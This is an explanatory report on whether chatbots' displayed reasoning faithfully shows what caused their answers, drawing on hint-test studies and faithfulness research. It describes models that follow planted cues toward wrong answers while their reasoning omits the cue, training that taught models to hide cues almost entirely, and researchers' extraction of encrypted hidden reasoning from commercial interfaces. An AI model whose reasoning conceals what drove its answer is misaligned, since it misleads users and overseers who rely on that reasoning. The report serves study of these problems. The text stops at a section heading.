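# Whether a chatbot's displayed reasoning shows how it reached its answer, and what this means for rewording a question

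## What a chatbot shows and what produces its answer

A chatbot answers questions in ordinary language. Nearly every current chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from a great deal of text to predict how a text continues. Many chatbots show reasoning along with the answer, either as steps inside the reply or in a separate panel that fills up while the user waits. In this report, "displayed reasoning" means any text shown in this way. Most chatbots will also explain an answer afterwards if asked.

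People use a chatbot's displayed reasoning to repair bad answers. Suppose someone asks which of two phone contracts costs less over two years. The first is £20 a month, and the second is £18 a month plus a £60 connection fee. The user adds that the second one looks nicer. The chatbot wrongly picks the second, which costs £492 in total, while the first costs £480. The displayed reasoning multiplies out the monthly prices but leaves out the fee. The user concludes that the chatbot overlooked the fee, and asks again with a reminder to include it. Google recommends this practice in its guide for developers who build on its Gemini models. When an answer disappoints, it advises them to study the summary of the model's reasoning, see how the model broke down the task, and use that to steer it to a better result.

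The reminder will help if the missing fee caused the mistake. But the remark about the second contract may have led the model to choose that contract, and the model may have left out the fee because it was already going to choose it. In that case, the new wording leaves the real cause in place. A better answer on the second try would not show which explanation is right, since the same question can get different answers on different tries. The usefulness of the displayed reasoning for rewording a question therefore depends largely on whether it is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what caused the answer. The way a model writes helps explain why it might not be faithful.

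### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the output of the layer below and mixes in information from earlier tokens. At the end of one trip through the network, called a pass, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

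The software then picks one token, usually by a random choice weighted by the probabilities, which is called sampling. After the words "The cheaper contract is the", a model might give "first" a probability of 70% and "second" 25%, with the remaining 5% spread over other tokens. Over many runs, about a quarter of the replies will continue with "second". The software adds the chosen token to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model for the next pass. A reply of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes.

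The software does not change a token once it has picked it; the model can only write a correction later in the text. Early choices therefore strongly affect what follows. If the software picks "second", every later pass works from a text that already favours the second contract, and a natural way to continue that text is to give a reason for choosing that contract.

In each pass, the network computes on lists of numbers that users don't see. The text it writes carries results from one pass to the next. Later passes can also look up some of the numbers computed for earlier tokens, which the software stores to save work. But in an ordinary model, the network would compute those numbers again if given the same text. Alona Fyshe describes a consequence in *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from the Canadian AI institute Amii. Researchers can stop a model, edit what it has written so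 far and restart it, and the restarted model cannot tell the edited text from its own.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, gives an example of how the text a model writes can help it reach an answer. Someone asks for two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. The model first tries 5 and 5 and writes that their product is 25. This failed attempt becomes part of the input to later passes, and the model goes on to try 3 and 7, which meet both conditions. The final answer can be very short, even though much more text came before it.

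With numbers this small, a capable model could also answer "3 and 7" straight away, doing all the work inside the passes and leaving no steps to read. Written steps matter more as problems get longer, because a pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence. Writing down an intermediate result lets the next pass start from there. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, likewise says that a model that answers directly has no scratch work and no chance to check a result or change its approach.

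This kind of text is called a chain of thought. A model writes it step by step before its final answer and can draw on it while writing that answer. Users once had to ask for a chain of thought, but models called reasoning models are trained to write a long one before they answer. OpenAI describes its GPT-5 reasoning models this way. It trains them by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Through this training, they learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

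Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, explains in the essay *An Alien Mind* that the company tries to score the outcomes of a model's reasoning and leave the reasoning itself unsupervised. The hope is that if training puts no pressure on the chain of thought to look good, it will give the model no reason to hide anything there. That seems sensible, but the scheme doesn't reward accurate description either. A chain of thought may earn its reward by leading to a good answer while leaving out much of what happened inside the model's passes. The share of the work that models can do without writing it down also seems to be growing, since Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models have become much smarter even without any verbalised reasoning.

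One recent design does more computation in each pass. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*, covered reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a "looped" model. In a looped model, some of the layers run several times on their own output before the model writes anything, so the model can build on intermediate results without writing them as text. OpenAI has not confirmed the design, though Raschka thinks it highly likely. Researchers disagree about how it affects what people can read of the model's reasoning. Some safety researchers told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible, and Pachocki said that Astra's depth of computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model. Astra still computes in passes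 and writes a chain of thought, but more of the work happens within the passes, where readers can't see it.

### What a user may be reading

The most familiar kind of displayed reasoning is a set of steps in the answer itself. The model writes these token by token like the rest of the reply, and they can affect the text that follows. In the phone example, a calculation in the reply can influence the sentence "The second contract is cheaper" only if it comes before that sentence. Even then, a reasoning model may have already reached its conclusion in text that the user does not see, and the steps in the reply may just present that finished work.

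That earlier text is the thinking text, a reasoning model's raw chain of thought, which is kept separate from the answer. The model produces it in an ordinary way, as the software developer Armin Ronacher illustrates with GPT-OSS, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to run. GPT-OSS writes a special marker to open its analysis, then ordinary text, then another marker to open the final answer. The surrounding software uses the markers to send the analysis and the answer to different places. The thinking text is part of the input to every pass that writes the answer, so it could have affected the answer.

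The steps a model writes in its reply are a poor substitute for its thinking text, at least in style. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* compares the two in six reasoning models, some open and some proprietary. The two kinds of text differed in a small set of recurring features, such as whether the text reads like self-talk, how it checks results, and whether it backtracks. For some of the models, one or two of these features were enough to tell the two apart more than 90% of the time. Someone who asks a reasoning model to "show your steps" is likely to get a different kind of text from the one the model worked with.

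A reasoning summary is a shortened rewrite of the thinking text that the company shows instead of the original. Unlike the thinking text, the summary could not have affected the answer, because the answering model does not work from it. Anthropic says that, for Claude, a different model writes the summary and the model that does the thinking never receives it. The summary can still describe thinking that affected the answer, and its value depends on how well it does so.

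OpenAI's guide for developers, *Reasoning models*, gives an example of such a summary for the question of what the capital of France is. The summary is several sentences long and includes remarks that Paris is a well-known fact, that the city is famous for history, art and culture, and that a hint of that charm might be nice but the answer should be clear and direct. The answer is "The capital of France is Paris." Nobody would think the remark about charm helped produce "Paris", though it may well describe a real part of the thinking text that made no difference to the result. With a longer summary, on a harder question, a reader cannot tell as easily which remarks mattered.

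A chatbot gives an after-the-fact explanation when the user gets an answer and then asks, "Why did you say that?" The model writes the explanation in new passes, which take the conversation so far as input. The answer already exists by then, so the explanation cannot have affected it, however sensible it sounds.

The model may not have its thinking text to consult at that point. According to OpenAI's guide, which covers GPT-5.5, questions and answers carry over to the next turn of a conversation, but reasoning tokens do not. Google explains that Gemini's interface for developers likewise treats each request as independent unless the developer's software sends back an encrypted record of the earlier thinking. But Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that several newer models, including the GPT-5.6 series and Claude Fable 5,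 keep reasoning from earlier turns.

When a model can no longer see its thinking text, it is in much the same position as a stranger explaining the answer from a transcript. Its explanation can still be right, as a stranger's can. But because the same network that produced the answer is processing the same words, some of the computation behind the answer may happen again and be available for the explanation. Experiments are needed to find out whether models use it.

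An explanation comes too late to affect the answer it explains, but it can affect the next one because it becomes part of the conversation the model takes as input. A user who rewords a question in the same chat therefore changes more than the wording, since the model now also works from its first answer and any explanation it gave. Even in a new chat, chatbots commonly add instructions from the company and notes from a memory of past conversations to the user's text, and rewording the question does not change these additions. Panfilov and colleagues recovered hidden reasoning from logs that developers had posted online, and found that in some cases it contained personal details that came from such a memory and were nowhere in the user's message.

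### What current products show

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not provide raw reasoning text. Anthropic is the most explicit about this. For every model covered in its guide, up to Claude Fable 5.2, the readable text is a summary, and no setting returns the original. The newest models return no reasoning text by default, so developers have to request the summary if they want it.

OpenAI also does not show the raw reasoning, but it provides a summary on request. It refers to a "summarizer", which is concise on some models and detailed on others, but does not identify what does the summarising. Ronacher presumes that closed models generally use some simple model for this. OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens and charges for them, so developers can see how much reasoning is hidden. In one sample response in its guide, 1,024 of the model's 1,186 output tokens were reasoning.

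ChatGPT users can choose how much thinking GPT-6.2 does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists the settings as Instant, Medium, High and Extra High. Choosing a higher setting does not give users access to the thinking text. Just after the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Raschka noted that OpenAI still hides most of this text from users, as it has since its first reasoning model, o1. When o1 came out in 2024, ChatGPT showed some details of the chain of thought but not the raw tokens, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

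Google returns what it calls thought summaries for Gemini, but only if the developer switches them on. It does not say what writes them. Google advises studying the model's reasoning when an answer disappoints, though the developer sees only a summary of that reasoning. An independent app built on any of these models can show its users less than the company returns, but not more.

Open models are the exception. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published the weights of its reasoning model R1, which are the numbers that define the network, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it and read every token it writes, including the thinking text. A website that hosts such a model may still hide or shorten that text. Closed models also used to show more of their reasoning. In a 2025 study, Anthropic described reasoning models, including its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as models that show their working,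 and compared Claude's chains of thought with R1's.

The companies made this change partly because rivals can train their own models on a published chain of thought, and because raw reasoning can contain private or dangerous material that the answer leaves out. Pachocki ranks another reason above the worry about rivals. If users could read the raw reasoning, OpenAI would come under pressure to make it presentable, and training it to look presentable would spoil it as evidence of what the model is doing. In his view, showing users a summary keeps the original reliable for the company's own monitors. This is reasonable, but it leaves users without the evidence that the company keeps.

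Outsiders have had little chance to check how much the summaries lose, because they could not see the original thinking text. Panfilov and colleagues found a way to recover it. The companies send the full thinking text to the developer's computer in encrypted form, so that the developer's software can return it with the next request. The researchers passed encrypted blocks from strong models to weaker models from the same company and got the weaker models to copy out the contents in plain text. They had no originals to check the copies against, so they used 120 programming problems to compare the length of each recovered text with the number of thinking tokens the company had reported. The two figures were close for most problems. This is good evidence that the method recovers about the right amount of text, though it does not guarantee that every word is correct.

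The recovered text was more detailed than the official summaries, as one would expect. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas. Comparing the amount of detail doesn't test that claim, because a summary's length doesn't determine whether it includes the consideration that decided the answer. If the summary doesn't mention the connection fee, the person with the two phone contracts can't tell whether the fee was missing from the thinking text or the model considered it at length and the summariser left it out. Reminding the model about the fee makes sense only in the first case.

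## What it means for displayed reasoning to be faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), written before reasoning models existed, distinguishes two qualities of explanations that earlier work had often conflated. An explanation of a neural network's output is faithful if it accurately reflects how the network reached that output, and plausible if people find it convincing.

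An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system with an extra component trained on human examples to write explanations. The component learns to produce what people find convincing, but nothing in that training connects its explanations with how the rest of the system works. Suppose a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation as an account of how the model reached its prediction. If the explanation is unfaithful, its plausibility makes matters worse, because the judge has less reason to look for the real basis of the prediction.

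Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju argue in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) that chatbot training favours plausibility. The models learn from a vast range of human writing and then from human feedback on their replies, so they become good at writing explanations that sound like a person's. Human feedback cannot reward faithfulness in the same way, because the people who give it see only the text. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge whether its explanation is faithful would not need the explanation.

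Faithfulness is also different from correctness. If the chatbot in the phone example picked the second contract because its calculation left out the fee, then showing that calculation is faithful even though the calculation is wrong. A model can also give a right answer with a flawless derivation that played no part in producing it. In the experiments in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), neither of two measures of unfaithfulness had a consistently clear link with whether the answer was right, though one rose with the model's uncertainty about its answer.

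An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the text that supposedly mattered to its output. It highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights more and so catch more errors, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works. This would be of limited use to someone rewording a question, because it would warn them that the answer was bad without showing them what to change.

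Researchers often take faithfulness for granted. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 whose abstracts mention chain of thought. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to sort the papers by how much each depended on the chain of thought being faithful. In 21.7% of them, a method or safety argument would fail if the chain of thought were unfaithful. The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous robotics (14 of 37).

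The overall figure is probably too high. One annotator classified 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and rejected 10 that GPT-4o had counted as relying on faithfulness. A random sample of 100 should contain only about 22 papers that GPT-4o had counted. Most of the rejected papers used chains of thought as part of a method without claiming that they explained anything. But even if only half the count is correct, more than a hundred papers rely on the assumption of faithfulness, which needs its own evidence.

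### Four requirements and a triangle

Barez and colleagues break faithfulness down into four requirements: causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. They illustrate these with the problem of finding the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical chain of thought squares the two sides to get 25 and 144, adds these to get 169, and takes the square root to find that the longest side, the hypotenuse, is 13 cm. It then adds 5, 12 and 13 to get a perimeter of 30 cm.

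Causal relevance means that each step affects the answer. One can test a step by replacing it with its opposite. Suppose someone edits the text to say that the hypotenuse is not 13 cm. If the model still answers 30 cm, that step did not affect the answer. This could easily happen here, because the triangle with sides 5, 12 and 13 is common in textbooks and the model may have learned its perimeter during training.

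Causal dependence means that the model's conclusion depends on the displayed steps, rather than coming from elsewhere and being justified by them. Barez and colleagues imagine adding the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to a question about a triangle. A model may work through the triangle as before, copy this line as its last step and answer 32 cm, without mentioning that the total came from the question.

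Relevance and dependence need the same kind of test. An answer causally depends on a step if changing or removing that step changes the answer. In the case of the copied total, the answer may well depend on the last written step, since the model can read 32 directly from it. But the answer does not depend on the work with squares and roots, and the text does not indicate where the 32 came from.

That omission is a failure of completeness, which requires the reasoning to include every critical cause of the answer. According to Barez and colleagues, a reader can use complete reasoning to predict how the model will behave. A reader of the text that ends in 32 would not guess that deleting a line from the question could change the answer back to 30.

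Soundness means that the steps follow standards of reasoning, such as logic or the rules of arithmetic. In another version of the triangle problem, the model writes that the hypotenuse is 16 cm, but later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" and gets the right perimeter. Following the written steps would have given 33 cm. The 13 must have come from computation that the text does not describe, so Barez and colleagues count this as a failure of relevance and completeness as well as soundness.

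They are less clear about whether soundness is necessary. They say it is not strictly required, since a model can reason badly, but then call all four requirements jointly necessary. For repairing answers, it is better to drop soundness. A model that wrote 16, used 16 and answered 33 would have given a faithful account of its error, which is what a user needs. The version with 16 and 13 is unfaithful because the model did not use the number it wrote.

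Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, give a mathematical definition that leaves soundness out. Write P for the prompt, meaning the question as the model receives it, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer. They require three things:

- The chain of thought is sufficient: H(A | C) is low. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so someone who has only the chain of thought can tell what the answer will be.
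- It is complete: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. I is mutual information, here the amount by which seeing the question would further reduce uncertainty about the answer.
- It is necessary: changing C changes A.

As they note, a chain of thought can be necessary and still omit something in the question that matters. Their version of completeness is weaker than it looks. Once the chain of thought is known, seeing the question cannot remove more uncertainty about the answer than remains, so I(P; A | C) can never be larger than H(A | C). If the chain of thought ends in "32 cm", hardly any uncertainty remains, and it counts as complete even if it never mentions the planted line. The formula detects an influence that bypasses the text, but not one that shaped the text and went unmentioned.

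### Leaving out a cause and stating a false one

An incomplete explanation leaves out a cause without stating a false one. In the phone example, suppose the missing fee and the remark about the nicer-looking contract both pushed the model towards the second contract. Displayed reasoning that contains only the faulty sum is incomplete, but reminding the model about the fee still fixes part of the problem. Now suppose only the remark affected the choice, but the model wrote that it chose the second contract because it was cheaper. That explanation gives a false cause, and correcting the price comparison would not address what caused the choice.

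The distinction between the two is not always sharp. Much displayed reasoning consists of a calculation followed by an answer, with no statement that one led to the other, but most readers will assume it did. If the calculation had no effect on the answer, the text misleads them even though it contains no false sentence.

Some omission is unavoidable, because a model computes far more than it can write. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares the capacity of a written token with that of the list of numbers inside an example network. A token carries about 15 bits of information, enough to pick one item from a vocabulary of about 33,000. The list has 2,560 entries of 16 bits each, or 40,960 bits, which is about 2,700 times as much. These figures are capacities, and much of what the list holds may have no bearing on the answer, but no short text could reproduce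 it all.

A model also does many things at once, which a text has to describe one at a time. Barez and colleagues suggest that a model working out 24 ÷ 3 might recall the answer as a fact, recognise it from the multiplication table for 8 and carry out the division, all in parallel. A written explanation will usually recount only one of these routes. Parallel routes also make causal relevance harder to judge. If an experimenter removes a written step that contributed to the answer, another route can take over and make the step look irrelevant.

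Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found. Any explanation approximates the process it describes, so a determined critic can always find inputs where it doesn't match that process. They proposed instead measuring how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks or kinds of input, and asking whether that is faithful enough for its use.

### How much a faithful account may omit

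Barez and colleagues ask that a chain of thought be a correct causal abstraction, a simplified description that keeps the important causes and gets the relations between them right. It doesn't have to include every computation. For example, "Find the third side, then add all three" could be a faithful account of the triangle calculation even though it leaves out how the model squared 12. But a faithful account must identify every causally important factor, so a text that omits the planted total fails this standard even if the rest is accurate.

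People may not be able to meet this standard either, but there are good reasons to want more from models. Barez and colleagues argue that a person's claims in a critical setting can be checked against documents and other evidence, while people often rely on a model's chain of thought without checking it. Training can also teach a model to keep its aims out of its chain of thought. And researchers may inspect the inside of a model in ways that would be unacceptable with a person's mind. These reasons do not show that current models can meet a higher standard than people.

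Responding to an earlier version of that argument, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that when a cue changes an answer and the chain of thought leaves it out, the text may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. Turning computation spread across a network into a linear story requires leaving some of it out. They suggest that a text has enough detail if an outside observer could use it to reach the same answer, which may be possible without any mention of the cue. A test that requires the text to mention one particular cue relies on the experimenter's view of what matters instead of what mattered to the model's answer, and so tends towards measuring plausibility rather than faithfulness.

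They support this with experiments in which some models were more likely to mention a cue at least once when given more tries. They also admit that their method cannot show whether a model followed a single route that used the cue and failed to report it, or followed several routes and described one that did not use the cue.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting a cue does not make the written steps false. Compression is a weak reason for leaving out the planted total, though, since mentioning it would take half a line. A better reason is that nearly any detail in a question can change the answer. If the user in the phone example had written £15 instead of £18, the right answer would have changed too, and no reader wants a list of every such detail.

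Readers already assume that the prices affected the answer, but not that a remark about looks did. If the remark did affect it, they need to know that to reword the question well. How much displayed reasoning may leave out therefore depends on what its readers assume and what they want to change. For someone trying to fix a bad answer, the demanding standard is closer to the right one.

### How people explain their own choices

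People also leave out causes when they explain their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a study in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when the interviewers asked for their reasons. When asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually all of them said no.

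Another of their experiments closely resembles the ones researchers now run on chatbots. In it, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to prompt a particular answer later. "Ocean" and "moon", for example, were meant to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, such pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

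Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices using general ideas about what would cause such choices. These explanations are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. A model that explains its answer afterward, using only the conversation, may be doing something similar.

The experiments have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson pointed out themselves. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and the factors that the experimenters varied may have been only part of the cause. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the causes of a decision are separate from the process of deciding, so the stocking study does not show that people cannot observe that process. This objection may successfully defend introspection, but it is little help to someone rewording a question, who wants to know about causes.

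The shoppers gave their reasons after choosing, but a chain of thought is written before the answer and can affect it. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) raised the issue of timing in reply to Nisbett and Wilson. People who think aloud during a task report what they are attending to at that moment, whereas people asked afterwards about something they never attended to have to infer an answer.

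A chain of thought is more like thinking aloud, but the text plays a larger role than speech does in the cases that most interested Ericsson and Simon, where the thinking would go on without the speech. A model's written steps are closer to those of a person doing a calculation on paper, who writes down 169, looks at it and then takes the square root. But a step can contribute to the answer in this way without showing where the step itself came from, as the copied total does.

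### Objections to the tests

To find out what caused an answer, researchers usually change something and see whether the answer changes, because reading the text alone cannot establish the cause. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual tests of this kind do not suit language models. These tests rest on assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg had identified earlier: that two models give the same outputs only if they reason in the same way, that a model gives similar answers to similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar, and that each part of an input contributes separately to the answer.

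Their most basic objection is that answers and explanations vary from run to run, so a changed answer after one edit may be due to chance. Repeating the test many times deals with much of this problem. If the model picks the second phone contract in 25 of 100 runs without the remark about looks and in 60 of 100 runs with it, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

Even removing a comma can change a model's answer, so an edit meant to remove one consideration may change the answer for an unrelated reason. Repetition does not solve this problem, but researchers can compare the edit with control edits, such as replacing the remark about looks with an equally long remark about the weather. The comparison makes an accidental effect of the wording a less likely explanation, though it cannot rule it out.

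Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that a model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. Models sometimes still label a review as positive or negative after every word expressing a feeling has been removed. This partly supports the tests. The researchers acknowledge that if an answer stays the same without the words an explanation credits, that is a sign the explanation was unfaithful.

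Edited inputs can also be so unnatural that the model refuses to answer, or can contain patterns that it exploits. Edits to the chain of thought have the same problem. Barez and colleagues note that deleting or rewriting a step may produce a chain unlike anything the model would have written, so the answer may change because the text is strange rather than because the step mattered.

The result can also depend on the measure used. Jia and colleagues compared two open models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. One model acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and the other in 54.3%. They also applied two measures of whether the chain of thought was necessary. The model that acknowledged hints more often ranked higher, as they expected, on the measure of how sensitive the answer was to small changes in the chain of thought, but lower on the measure that blocked the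 model's access to the chain of thought.

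## Influences on the answer that the reasoning leaves out

A hint test checks whether a model's reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. Researchers add a cue to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C, and see whether a model that follows the cue mentions it. Unlike someone reading ordinary displayed reasoning, the researchers know of something that probably influenced the answer, because they added it.

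### How a hint test works

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, sets out the procedure in four steps:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question with a cue that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the case only if the model now gives the answer that the cue points to.
4. Check whether the chain of thought from the second run acknowledges the cue.

Suppose the model first answers B, then answers C after reading about the professor. It has acknowledged the cue if it writes that the professor is probably right, but not if it argues for C purely from the facts in the question. The test result is the percentage of kept cases in which the model acknowledged the cue.

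The third step removes cases where the model stayed with B or moved to D, since a model that ignored the cue had no influence to report. A hint test therefore doesn't measure how easily cues sway a model. In Young's experiment on 12 open models, between 20.2% and 44.6% of answers moved to the cue, depending on the model.

Some answers would have moved to C anyway, because of sampling. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to hit on the suggested wrong answer by guessing. For multiple-choice questions, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a correction in 2025. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, give a formula for the corrected score, which can be written as:

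score = min( (m ÷ s) ÷ α, 1 )

Here s is the number of answers that changed to match the cue, and m is the number of those whose reasoning mentions the cue. The factor α is the estimated share of these changes caused by the cue rather than by chance. The "min" caps the score at 1.

One can estimate α by assuming that chance moves spread evenly over the options. For example, a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each, first without a cue and then with a cue that always points to an option it did not pick the first time. With the cue added, 200 answers move to the cued option and 80 move to the two remaining options, or 40 each. About 40 of the moves to the cued option are therefore probably due to chance as well. The cue then accounts for the other 160, so α is 160 ÷ 200, or 0.8. If 50 of the 200 chains of thought mention the cue, the uncorrected figure is 25% and the score is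 0.25 ÷ 0.8, or about 31%.

### The first results

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, before reasoning models were common. In one version, they showed models solved multiple-choice questions, with the options reordered so that the right answer was always A, and then asked a new question. Biasing models towards wrong answers lowered their accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Barez and colleagues report that the models' explanations never mentioned the order of the options and justified whatever answer the model had picked.

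Chen and colleagues applied the test to two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Some cues were opinions, and others were labels that looked like data about the question and included the answer. Anthropic reports that Claude mentioned the cue 25% of the time and R1 39%. One group of cues included a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Claude mentioned cues in this group 41% of the time and R1 19%.

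The chains of thought that omitted the cue were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so the models were not leaving it out to save space. Omissions also seemed to be more common on harder questions, where users have most reason to read the reasoning.

The researchers thought that if a model had to rely more on its written reasoning to solve hard problems, it might also write down more of what influenced it. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult maths and coding problems and rewarded it for correct answers. Its scores for disclosing influences on two sets of questions at first rose by 63% and 41% of their starting values, then levelled off at 28% and 20% despite much more training.

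In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that cues pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99% of the time, but in most versions of the experiment they mentioned the cue in less than 2% of cases. For example, a model asked which of four things increases the risk of cancer, with a cue pointing to fish, might write a long argument for fish without mentioning the cue. The reward depended only on the answer, so mentioning the cue did not increase it.

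Anthropic acknowledges that the questions were easy enough for the models to answer without a chain of thought. When a model can solve a problem only by writing out its steps, it may be less able to leave out what it used. The results therefore apply most clearly to questions that a model can answer without written reasoning, which probably include many everyday requests for advice or a quick judgement.

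### Why later scores differ so much

Young's results look much better. He gave 12 open reasoning models 498 questions with cues that pointed to wrong answers, and used a Claude model to judge whether they acknowledged the cue. By that measure, they did so in 69.7% of the cases where they had switched to the answer the cue pointed to. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size made little difference. Two models of the same size, with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

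R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the figure Chen and colleagues reported. A third test, *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, put the same model at 59%. Young suggests that his cues were more explicit, that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the model may have changed since the earlier test. He also did not correct for chance, but doing so could only have raised his figures.

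How often models acknowledge a cue also depends on the kind of cue. In Young's experiment, they acknowledged 79.4% of the cues presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 53.9% of those that gave an expert's opinion and 35.5% of those that said the model had chosen a certain answer in an earlier conversation. The last figure is worrying for anyone who rewords a question in the same chat, where the model's earlier answer really is part of the input.

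Casual opinions seem to go unmentioned even more often. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, the user asks whether the sentence "Zack Greinke struck out" is plausible and adds that they like the option "implausible". This resembles the remark about the nicer-looking phone contract much more than a fake answer key does. With cues like this, two small open models released in 2026 had corrected scores of only 22.5% and 12.0%.

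Luo and colleagues also told the models to ignore any opinion the user had expressed. Among answers that still changed to match the cue, the scores fell to 1.9% and zero. So even if a user adds such an instruction and the reasoning doesn't mention their opinion, the opinion may still have affected the answer.

The result also depends on the method used to judge whether the reasoning acknowledges a cue. Young's second method searched for telltale words and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models. It found an overall acknowledgement rate of 82.6%, compared with 69.7% for the Claude judge. For cues that gave an expert's opinion, the rates were 97.3% and 53.9%. The word search counted any chain of thought that mentioned the expert's opinion, while the Claude judge had to decide whether the model relied on it.

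Deciding whether the reasoning acknowledges a cue can be hard. In one case from another test, R1 answered a question about whether a buyer could rely on an oral price that contradicted a written contract. Its reasoning worked through the relevant legal rule, but also included a remark that data attached to the question gave the answer as B, which "confirms" the conclusion. One judge model counted this as acknowledging the cue. Another did not, since the legal argument seemed to lead to B without it. It is impossible to tell from the text alone which judge is right, because it doesn't show what R1 would have concluded without the attached data.

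### What newer models mention

In August 2026, a replication of Chen and colleagues' hint test found that all thirty models tested, including ten Claude models and ten from OpenAI, sometimes switched to wrong answers that the cues pointed to. An automated research system ran the experiments. The newer Claude models switched less often than the older ones, but far more often than Anthropic had suggested. In its documentation for several models released in 2025, Anthropic had said that hint tests were no longer informative because newer models rarely used the cues. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, followed a pattern of black squares marking a wrong option on 24% of questions.

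OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were among the most likely to follow a cue toward a wrong answer, and their displayed reasoning rarely mentioned the cue. But the researcher could see only summaries of the reasoning, so the result isn't good evidence about what the full reasoning included. It still matters to users, who also see only summaries.

The replication did not reproduce the original results for R1. The model followed wrong cues much less often than Chen and colleagues had found, and a recent Claude judge rated its reasoning as much more faithful. When the much older Claude 3 Opus judged the same text, the mention rate was close to the original 39%. The choice of judge may therefore explain much of the difference in the mention rate, but it cannot explain why R1 followed fewer cues. Until someone explains that, the original R1 figures deserve less weight than they usually get.

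All thirty models were more likely to acknowledge a wrong cue than a right one, by a median of 34 percentage points. *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Cornish and Rogers, 2025) reports a larger gap for R1 on 445 logic puzzles. R1 acknowledged a strong misleading hint in 94.6% of cases but mentioned fewer than 2% of helpful hints. The helpful hints did affect what R1 wrote, since it rechecked its answers significantly less often when it had one.

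Part of this gap may come from the method. A researcher can test a right cue only on questions that the model first got wrong, and models often get such questions right on a second try without help. These chance changes favor the right answer, which violates the assumption that they spread evenly over the options and makes α too high and the score too low. To check this, the replication dropped every question that a model got right at least once in several tries without the cue. That removed about 41% of the questions and cut the median gap to 19 points, but the gap remained for all thirty models.

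Once a cue has pointed a model to the right answer, the model can find other good reasons for it, whereas a wrong answer has less to support it apart from the cue. The model's reasoning is more likely to mention something in the question that pushed it towards a mistake than something that pushed it towards the right answer, which is mildly encouraging for someone trying to fix a bad answer.

### Cues that are not in the user's question

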